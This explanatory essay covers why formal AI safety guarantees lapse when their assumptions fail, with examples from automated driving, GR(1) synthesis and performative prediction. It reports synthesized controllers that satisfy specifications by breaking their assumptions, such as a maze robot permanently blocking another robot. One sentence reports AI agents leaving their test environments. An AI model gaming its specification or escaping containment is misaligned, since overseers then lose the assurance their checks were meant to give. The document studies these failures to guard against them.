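# When an AI System or an Adversary Breaks the Conditions of a Safety Guarantee

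## What a safety guarantee assumes about operating conditions

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system will meet a safety specification, or a bound on the probability that it will, provided that stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts that engineers have long used such formal proofs for flight controllers and medical devices. Some AI researchers now want them for far more capable and autonomous systems. The assumptions mostly concern operating conditions, such as how crowded a road is, how well tyres grip it and how the people nearby behave. Some of these conditions stay the same whatever the system does, but others change because the system acts, people adjust to it or somebody attacks it. The guarantee can then lapse even if the proof contains no mistakes.

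In logical notation a guarantee is an implication,

A ⇒ G

where A stands for the assumptions taken together and G for the specification. A valid proof rules out exactly one combination, the one in which A is true and G is false. If A is false, the system may still be safe, or it may not, and the proof gives no information either way. (A system can even satisfy the formula by making A false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.)

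The same holds for guarantees in terms of probability. Suppose a proof shows that, when A holds, the chance of a violation is at most δ. Then the overall chance obeys

P(violation) ≤ δ + P(A fails).

According to *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), robots and vehicles often need failure rates below 10⁻⁶. But if one trip in a thousand is on a road more slippery than the proof allows, the bound on the right is about 10⁻³, and reducing δ further hardly improves it.

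### Model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) is the best-known statement of the proposal to give AI systems safety guarantees. This position paper, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defines a family of approaches with three common parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

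The guarantee is relative to the world model. Formally, this model is a function m that takes the present state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it has observed so far. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The calculation uses the model rather than the real world, so the assumption A is now the claim that the world behaves in one of the ways that m allows.

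Because m returns a set, a modeller need not assign a probability to every outcome. For example, the modeller can specify that a pedestrian may wait or step out, without assigning a probability to either. The verifier must then show that the system can handle both.

### An automated fleet

In automated driving, the set of conditions under which a guarantee is meant to hold is called the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a system whose domain is small enough for strong assurance. Automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, needs only a simple sensor such as radar and control laws derived from vehicle dynamics. Engineers can assure it within a domain such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Outside that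 domain it may brake unnecessarily, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. A fully self-driving car has a wider domain and is harder to assure, since it must build its picture of the road with machine-learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of that picture by the traditional standards of critical systems.

Suppose an operator runs 500 automated cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a motorway with four lanes in each direction, and the cars' perception works. The proof of safety assumes three things.

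The first condition is a maximum traffic density of 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane, over any stretch of 200 metres. The sensors reach 100 metres ahead and 100 metres behind, so a car never has to track more than 20 vehicles on its own side of the road, and the engineers have shown that its planning software responds within half a second for that number. The second is a coefficient of friction μ of at least 0.5. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, which comes to 64 metres. The car covers another 12.5 metres during the half second of planning, so it stops within about 76 metres, well inside its sensor range. The third is that drivers behind keep a gap of at least 30 metres, react within a second and brake as hard as the car in front. They then use 25 metres of the gap and stop with 5 metres left. It follows that a fleet car can always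 stop short of a stationary obstacle in its lane without being hit from behind.

An operating condition is exogenous if the system's actions do not affect it, and endogenous if those actions, or people's responses to them, can change it. Frost on the motorway is exogenous. Traffic density is endogenous because the fleet is part of the traffic, and so is the gap that other drivers keep, because they can adjust it in response to the fleet. The terms come from causal modelling, where they mean something slightly different. In the causal models that Dalrymple and colleagues describe in an appendix, a variable is exogenous when factors outside the model determine its value. If a modeller writes no equation for traffic density, it is exogenous in the model even though the fleet still affects it.

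This difference affects how the operator can estimate P(A fails). When the condition concerns frost, the operator can estimate this probability from weather records before launching the fleet. But the probability that an endogenous condition fails depends on the policy, and earlier records don't include the fleet's effect on the road.

**The system's own actions.** The operator's routing software sends every car down whichever road is fastest. One car makes no noticeable difference to traffic density, but several hundred raise it to 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane on some stretches. Each car there has 32 vehicles to track, and the proof that the planner responds within half a second no longer applies. The planner may well still respond in time to avoid a crash, since 64 metres of braking and 100 metres of sight leave it nearly a second and a half to spare, but nobody has shown that it will.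 Repeating a single-car proof for each of 500 cars would not reveal the problem, because each proof can treat the density as given.

**People's responses.** Drivers notice that the fleet cars are careful and predictable, and some start following them more closely, at 15 metres. The next time a fleet car brakes fully, the driver behind runs into it at a relative speed of about 18 km/h. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe test miles support an estimate of the failure rate only until drivers grow more aggressive around automated cars.

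**Adversaries.** If someone pours oil on the road just before a queue of stationary traffic, friction falls to 0.3, the stopping distance grows to 119 metres, and a car that first detects the queue at 100 metres cannot stop in time. Frost would reduce friction just as much, but an adversary looks for the spot where a slippery road is most dangerous. The operator can therefore learn very little about the risk of an attack from statistics on how often the motorway is slippery.

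### What the framework requires

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects, meaning it should allow for more than will actually happen. A footnote adds that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume distribution shift will occur, meaning that the data the system meets in use will differ from the data it was built or tested on.

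The fleet's model can therefore no longer treat traffic density as a fixed number. It needs an equation for density that includes the fleet's own routing as an input, and the verifier has to check that the resulting traffic stays within what the planner can handle. The operator must now trust the equation instead of the fixed number, which is an improvement only if the equation is right.

Next, in their driving example, monitors check during operation whether the assumptions about the operating domain still hold, and hand over to a backup system, if possible before those assumptions fail. The backup meets a smaller core specification and rests on weaker assumptions, because switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe either. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that the vehicle must not only detect a change but also work out what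 it implies for safe operation. If friction is known to have dropped to 0.3, the implication is simple, because a fleet car can again stop within 100 metres if it slows to 80 km/h. But if the car detects the oil only when its own wheels slide, the detection comes too late.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the literature on learned world models, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not show that these models are safe, because errors in observation, planning or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

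The last and most direct requirement is to write the boundary of the model into the specification, so that a system that leaves it counts as unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for a very ambitious kind of world model, one derived from the laws of physics, where the specification would forbid moving the system beyond the domain in which those laws are known to be accurate. That boundary is remote, but the fleet operates close to the boundary of its own model, and how well the idea carries over depends on the condition. The operator can cap the number of its own cars on a road, which at least limits its share of the traffic density. It can't forbid frost, though it can keep the cars parked when frost is forecast.

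### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics doubt that world models of this quality are possible outside narrow settings. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that the framework has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a similar objection, using the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing.

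A commenter on Dickson's essay argues that proving a program does what its author wants is hard but feasible, as, more or less, is proving that attackers cannot stop it from doing so. Proving that the program harms nothing elsewhere is much harder. It might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet, and to rule that out, the proof would need a model of every system the program could reach. This difficulty bears directly on endogenous conditions and on the requirement to model all relevant effects.

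Ammann (2025) gives the fullest reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, can be true without predicting the temperature. She says one can guarantee that a virus will not infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting anything that might let the virus in. She concedes that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

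Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection, so here too they propose to specify a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check every one. The assumption about following drivers already describes such a set, namely drivers who stay 30 metres back, react within a second and brake as hard as the car ahead. The operator could widen it to include drivers who stay only ten metres back. The assumption would then be true on more roads, but the fleet could go no faster than 36 km/h, because at a higher speed a driver who takes a full second to react would travel more than ten metres before braking. If the set also included drivers who ram other cars on purpose, no policy would pass verification.

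The dispute comes down to whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to permit a useful system. Hatfield-Dodds, replying under Ammann's post, called the claim that such models are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Someone suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by messages shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Hatfield-Dodds also said that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That seems too quick, because if the guarantee is conditional, one would want to monitor whether its condition holds.

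Proponents have two more general replies. First, every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a road test at least samples real drivers as they react to the real car. Second, AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans, the ones people fear most, could exist only if accurate world models were possible. That may be true, but a model buried in a neural network is of little use to an auditor.

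Verification may also take too much computation. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, had already answered a related objection in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He argued that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design their own to be easy to verify. That works for software and hardware, but not for the other drivers, whom engineers don't design.

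Ammann sets a similar limit. She recommends the approach for fields with solid scientific understanding, such as power grids and supply chains, and thinks it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their actions to average out. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable AI system needs a world model that also covers the social and mental worlds. If both are right, guarantees are hardest to obtain where conditions depend on how people respond.

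Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest public programme built on the framework, and it has moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had advanced so quickly that the money would do more good in verification tools than in specialised AI systems to use them. The revised plan of May 2026, which his successor Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI*, starts with cybersecurity and leaves physical systems such as energy and transport until the tools mature. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that engineers would keep an unsafe AI in a container and release only products, such as pieces of software, that come with their own proofs, and that the idea was never to prove the AI itself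 safe.

As AI does more of the proving, assumptions make up a growing share of what people must take on trust. According to the 2026 plan, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as verification scales up, and humans will have to audit these most carefully.

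## Controllers that satisfy a specification by breaking its assumptions

A controller can make an assumption false even when the assumption looks reasonable to a human auditor. The clearest examples come from reactive synthesis, in which software builds a controller instead of checking one that somebody has written. The designer writes an assumption A about the environment and a requirement G, which researchers in the field call a guarantee. The tool then looks for a controller that satisfies the specification A ⇒ G against every possible behaviour of the environment. Any controller it finds is correct by construction, and if none exists, the specification is called unrealizable.

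The specification A ⇒ G is true whenever the assumption A is false, so a controller that can make A false can satisfy the specification without achieving the guarantee G. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

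### A robot in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show an established synthesis tool producing a controller that satisfies its specification by breaking the assumptions. The controller steers a robot that shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | robot's goal | passage | obstacle's goal |
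| **Lower row** | obstacle's goal; obstacle starts here | passage | robot's goal; robot starts here |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. In each round, the obstacle moves first, by at most one cell and never into an occupied one. The robot sees the obstacle's move and then moves under the same rules. The robot must keep visiting both of its goal cells forever.

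The robot can't keep visiting both of its goal cells against an arbitrary obstacle, which could stay in the passage forever. The designer therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot with its own job, which also keeps visiting both of its goal cells. Nobody knows the other robot's exact program, but the assumption implies that it always clears the passage eventually.

In the intended strategy, the robot and the obstacle take turns moving. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower middle cell and waits again. Once the obstacle has reached the upper right, the robot moves up and then left to its own goal. The way back is symmetrical.

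The tool, called slugs, instead produced a controller that blocks the obstacle. If the obstacle sets off at once, the robot lets it through to the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the obstacle waits, the robot moves into the passage and stays there. Either way, the obstacle can never again reach one of its goals, so A is false and the specification is satisfied, even though the robot never visits the upper left.

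Blocking is also the simpler solution. The tool's controller, which blocks, has 10 internal states, whereas the one that Majumdar and colleagues' method builds for the same maze has 46. A designer who picks the smallest controller that satisfies the specification would therefore wrongly pick the one that blocks.

### GR(1) specifications

The maze problem belongs to a class called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its core is a formula of the form

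(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) ⇒ (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ)

where □◇ means "infinitely often". In the maze, A₁ and A₂ say that the obstacle is in one or the other of its goal cells, and G₁ and G₂ say the same of the robot. Conditions of this kind are liveness conditions, which demand that something keeps happening. A GR(1) specification can also contain conditions on the starting state and safety conditions, which must hold at every step, such as the rule against entering an occupied cell.

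Engineers like GR(1) because it gives up some expressiveness for much faster synthesis. Synthesis from full linear temporal logic, of which GR(1) is a part, takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For GR(1), the time grows only with the square of the size of the game. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1), states that the class covers most of the patterns people commonly want to specify.

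Tools such as slugs close part of the loophole by reading the implication strictly, so the controller must keep its safety requirements for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a component that answers requests. The assumption A is that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before the component has granted it. If the component never grants anything, the environment cannot satisfy A. When G requires a grant in the very next step, the strict reading rules out such a component, because it breaks G before anyone has broken A. But when G requires only that a grant comes eventually, the component can put it off forever without breaking G first.

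### Keeping the assumption achievable

Majumdar and colleagues add a second condition on the controller, which they call non-conflictingness. From every point that play can reach, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that meets its liveness assumptions. In symbols, let L(f) be the set of infinite plays that are possible when the controller follows strategy f, L(A) the set of plays in which the assumptions hold, and pfx the set of all finite beginnings of a set of plays. Then f is non-conflicting if

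pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)).

The blocking robot fails this test as soon as it parks, while the robot that takes turns passes the test because the obstacle can always finish its trip.

No single run can show whether the condition holds. Suppose the obstacle never leaves the lower left cell and the robot waits in the lower right forever. A robot that takes turns would produce this run, and so would one that plans to seize the lower left cell as soon as the obstacle leaves. The two robots differ only in what they would do if the obstacle moved. One therefore cannot express the condition as an extra formula about runs and give it to an ordinary synthesis tool. Checking the condition requires examining every branch that the controller allows, so a log of the robot's past behaviour is not enough.

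The new algorithm does this by changing one part of the standard one. Take the simplest case, with one assumption and one requirement. Let Q be the set of all positions in the game, F_A the positions that count towards the assumption and F_G those that count towards the requirement. Pre(P) is the set of positions from which the controller can make sure that the next position lies in P. The standard algorithm computes the controller's winning positions as

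νZ. μY. νX. (F_G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ ((Q∖F_A) ∩ Pre(X)).

μ marks a set that the algorithm grows from the empty set until it stops changing, and ν marks a set that it shrinks from all of Q until it stops changing. The formula has three such sets, one inside the other, so it is a three-nested fixed point. F_G ∩ Pre(Z) contains the positions where the controller has reached its goal and can keep winning. Pre(Y) contains the positions from which it can force a step closer to the goal.

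The remaining part, (Q∖F_A) ∩ Pre(X), contains the positions from which the controller can keep play outside F_A. It is meant to let the controller wait while the environment has not yet done its share. But it also includes positions in which the controller has permanently trapped the environment, and the algorithm cannot distinguish these from positions in which the controller is only waiting.

Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth set W, which grows from nothing inside the other three, and replace Pre(X) with a conditional version. A waiting position now counts as winning only if two things are true:

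- some move, by whichever player's turn it is, leads into W;
- the controller can make sure that the next position lies either in W or among the waiting positions in X.

Since W grows outwards from the goal, every position in it has a finite path to progress. The algorithm ranks positions by their distance along these paths, and the controller must move to a lower rank on each of its turns until it reaches its goal. Under this rule, a robot can wait for the obstacle, but it can't park in the lower left forever.

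A controller might still cycle among its own goals in a way that keeps the environment from ever reaching its own. To rule this out, the designer checks whether every play that satisfies G also satisfies A. If not, the designer adds the missing assumption to the controller's goals. This doesn't affect correctness, because A ⇒ G and A ⇒ (G ∧ A) are true in exactly the same runs.

### What the fourth fixed point costs

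In theory the extra nesting costs almost nothing. The time for a formula with d alternating fixed points grows as n^⌈d/2⌉, where n is the number of positions, and rounding up gives n² for both three and four. (This applies to symbolic algorithms, which handle whole sets of positions at once. For algorithms that list positions one by one, the new method has a worse bound than the standard one.)

In practice it takes much more computation. Majumdar and colleagues added their algorithm to slugs and ran both versions on larger mazes, using a 2 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory.

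| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per player | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

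The standard algorithm blocked the obstacle in every one of these mazes, so its speed there means little. For a fairer comparison, the researchers made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle move two cells per round and jump over the robot. The standard algorithm then returned proper strategies, taking 37 seconds for the 3 × 20 maze, compared with 163 for the full method. The relative gap was wider in the 63 × 2 maze, at 2 seconds compared with 54. The researchers also tried a shortcut that considers fewer combinations of goals, but it found no strategy in any maze wider than three cells, and it was slower than the full method in the original 3 × 20 maze.

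Apart from the mazes, the only tests were three benchmarks that come with slugs. These benchmarks have no liveness assumptions to break, and both algorithms gave the same answers on them in almost the same time. The results therefore provide little evidence about industrial specifications.

### Other ways to handle assumptions

Breaking assumptions is only one of the faults that Bloem and colleagues find in the plain implication. They list four goals for a synthesized system:

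- **Be correct:** fulfil the requirements whenever the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy:** fulfil them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** if success is impossible in the worst case, still try for it in the other cases.
- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

The plain implication achieves only one of the four goals, correctness. Laziness matters a lot for safety. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the designers of a flight control system assumed that fewer than 100 planes would arrive at once, so when 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to stop serving planes altogether. Bloem and colleagues reviewed eleven approaches and found none that meets all four goals. Non-conflicting synthesis, which came later, adds cooperation to correctness but does not address laziness.

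An older remedy is to choose better assumptions. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption on its own, whatever the system does. The original maze fails this test, but the maze with the jumping obstacle passes. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, confirm that the plain implication is safe to use when an assumption meets this requirement. The rule is sound, but it excludes the very endogenous conditions that cause the problem.

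Designers can check in advance whether a specification is "well-separated", meaning that the controller cannot force a violation of the assumptions. The check replaces the requirement with one that is impossible to meet and tests whether the controller can still satisfy the specification. If it can, it must be doing so by breaking an assumption. The tools that come with Spectra help engineers deal with specifications that are not well-separated.

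*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) goes further and ranks 14 levels of cooperation. At the highest level, the controller enforces both A and G by itself. Another level matches the non-conflicting condition. At lower levels, the controller can enforce neither A nor G but keeps it possible for both to hold. Their method builds a controller that starts at the highest level it can enforce and moves up whenever the environment's behaviour permits. For full temporal logic, this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary synthesis does.

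The motivating example is a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's. Its specification requires little jitter as long as the pilot's inputs are well behaved. Those inputs depend partly on the forces the pilot feels, so the stabilizer can satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic steering, which breaks the assumption.

Brenguier and colleagues' assume-admissible synthesis gives each player its own objective. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does at least as well against every strategy the other players might use, and strictly better against at least one. The aim is to find a controller that wins against all undominated strategies of the other players, on the assumption that no player uses a dominated one.

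Their example is an operating system's scheduler that serves a device driver. Several earlier methods accept a solution in which the two follow one exact script and sabotage each other after the first deviation (the scheduler, for instance, never schedules anything again). Under the new rule, each side can choose any of its own good strategies, and the combination still works. However, the designer must know the environment's goals and trust it to pursue them sensibly. Majumdar and colleagues consider this a stronger assumption than theirs, which is only that the environment meets its liveness conditions unless something prevents it. For human drivers, the new rule's assumption seems too strong, since people often act against their own goals.

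### Work since 2024

Obliging games generalize the idea behind non-conflictingness. In these games, the system must always achieve a strong objective while keeping a weaker one achievable if the environment cooperates. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) gives new methods for solving them.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) addresses both laziness and assumption-breaking. Its example is a vacuum cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. The robot could satisfy this specification by standing in front of a door so that it can never open. A non-conflicting robot, which the paper calls "graceful", doesn't block doors, but it may stop cleaning altogether if one door stays shut. The obvious way to add robustness against failed assumptions takes time doubly exponential in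 the number of assumptions and requirements.

Another approach computes a separate strategy for each possible subset of assumptions, which takes singly exponential time, and lets the robot learn during operation which subset is true. Learning this is difficult for liveness conditions, because no finite record can refute them. For example, a door that has been shut for a year may still open tomorrow. A monitor therefore outputs a likelihood between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, and the robot uses it to choose a strategy. In benchmarks, the robot settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps.

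The proof that it settles also assumes that, as long as the robot blocks no doors, its behavior doesn't affect which doors keep opening. That may be reasonable for doors, but it excludes cases where people change their habits because of the robot.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, used slugs to build supervisors for robots, including a quadcopter flown indoors. They run the well-separation test before synthesis and search each finished controller for traps. The search was necessary because, with one way of writing the assumption about retries after a failed action, slugs could return formally correct controllers that enter cycles from which the robot can never reach its goal. Their software blocks the deployment of such controllers, but it does not enforce non-conflictingness and only gives a warning when the well-separation test fails.

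### Where the method stops

Non-conflicting synthesis protects liveness assumptions, but the automated fleet's three conditions (traffic density, friction and the gap behind) are safety assumptions. If the controller also chose the cars' routes, its specification might assume that density stays at or below 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Under the strict reading, the cars would have to stop safely until the density passed 25. But the controller could push the density past 25 by sending all the cars to one stretch of road, after which the specification would require nothing. The operator would do better to move the condition from A to G, at least for the share of the traffic that the fleet controls, so that the controller has to maintain it. For continuous quantities, this leads to invariant sets, which are regions of states that a controller can keep the system inside.

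The method also needs an explicit game model, with every relevant position and move written down. Omissions can cause damage even in a toy. Maoz and Ringert built a Lego forklift whose specification did not forbid lifting cargo that was already lifted. The synthesized controller did this and destroyed the lifting mechanism. For an AI agent with network access, the model would have to include every computer the agent could reach. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents left their test environments. By leaving, the agents made the assumption of containment false.

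Finally, an environment that can meet its assumptions in the model may be unable to do so in reality. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the obstacle in their maze might need to return to the lower left to recharge its battery before going on to the upper right. The robot, waiting in the lower middle cell, would then block the obstacle, even though the robot's strategy is non-conflicting. People are more often unwilling than unable to meet an assumption. A driver behind a fleet car can always stay 30 metres back, so a controller could leave that option open at every moment and still drive so predictably that most drivers follow at 15 metres.

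## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Drivers who follow a fleet car more closely also make the operator's data outdated. Researchers call a prediction or decision rule performative when using it changes the data used to evaluate it. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Economists studied such feedback in the 1950s, but *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that statistics and machine learning did not take up the economists' work. The standard theory in those fields assumes that models cannot affect the source of the data.

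Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They introduced a function D, the distribution map, which gives for each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying it. (In causal terms, D(θ) describes the data after an intervention that sets the model to θ.) A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

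PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model's deployment produces. An operator who deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains will get the same model.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that one deployment is enough to test whether a model is stable. Confirming that it is optimal would require knowing how people would respond to every other model.

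### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each coin has a visible feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the base effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the feedback from forecast to outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the forecast.

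When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, coins with X = +1 land heads 70% of the time before anyone deploys a model, so ordinary training gives θ = 0.2. Deploying this model raises the frequency to 74%, and the best fit to the new data is θ = 0.24. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, a value that retraining leaves unchanged.

The optimum is a different value, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, which minimizes the average loss PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

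| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Resulting frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates by more than six percentage points, but its average loss is lower because the exaggeration pushes the coins further from 50:50, which makes them easier to predict.

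### When retraining converges

Whether retraining settles down depends partly on how strongly the data react to a change of model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 changes two in every hundred tosses from tails to heads when X = +1, and from heads to tails when X = −1, so the sensitivity is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

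The other two quantities describe the loss. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance to 0.25 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

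Without the condition, retraining can cycle indefinitely. Suppose an app publishes a number between 0 and 1 as its forecast of a traffic jam on a road. If the forecast is ½ or more, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If it is lower, they all take the road and cause a jam. Retraining on the latest data produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 and are always wrong, and no stable forecast exists. Retraining can cycle even when the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, for which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

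Adjusting the model gradually does not help either. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that γ/β is the same sharp limit on sensitivity for gradient descent, which changes the model a little at a time. The paper also distinguishes updating a model from deploying it, since only deployment changes the data. In its experiments, deploying after every update worked better when feedback was weak, and collecting more data between deployments worked better when feedback was strong.

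Feedback can also be harmless. In a travel-time example from the same paper, a forecast of a slow trip keeps some drivers away, which shortens the trip. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes without a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay reduces the actual delay by 0.2 minutes. With repeated retraining, the predicted delay goes from 12 minutes to 9.6, then 10.1, and settles at 10, which is both stable and optimal.

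### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took the records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan, from a public data set with ten features per person. Applicants could alter three of the features, namely how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they held. In each round the lender fitted a logistic regression, and every applicant, starting from the original record, shifted these three features by ε times the lender's weights so as to look less risky. Whether they would default did not change. (This is strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction.)

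The tests covered feedback strengths from 0.01 to 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds at the small values but not at the large ones, so convergence first failed somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The theorem guarantees convergence only for feedback strengths below γ/β, which was less than 0.03 in this set-up, so it covered only one of the tested values, 0.01.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports a way to reduce the swings. In another credit simulation, retraining the lender's model on data pooled from several past deployments produced smaller oscillations than retraining it on only the latest data, though the risk was sometimes higher along the way. After 50 rounds, all versions had reached roughly the same stable model.

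In both simulations, the researchers themselves specified how applicants would react. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying many models in the real world, which would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. Operators can therefore seldom estimate ε reliably before launch, and without a reliable estimate the convergence theorem is of little use as a guarantee.

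### How far a stable model can be from the best one

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data and is γ-strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that retraining often finds a nearly optimal model. For the coin, the bound is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.083.

But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can be too loose to mean anything. In its counterexample, deploying a model with parameter θ makes every data point z equal to εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model converges to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available. The same happens for any sensitivity ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

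Miller and colleagues recommend optimizing the performative risk directly, by estimating the distribution map from trial deployments and then choosing the model that does best under that estimate. This requires predicting how data would respond to models that nobody has deployed yet. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) describe this as a form of counterfactual extrapolation and warn that stable models may be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can bound the feedback in advance.

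### Stability without conditions on the map

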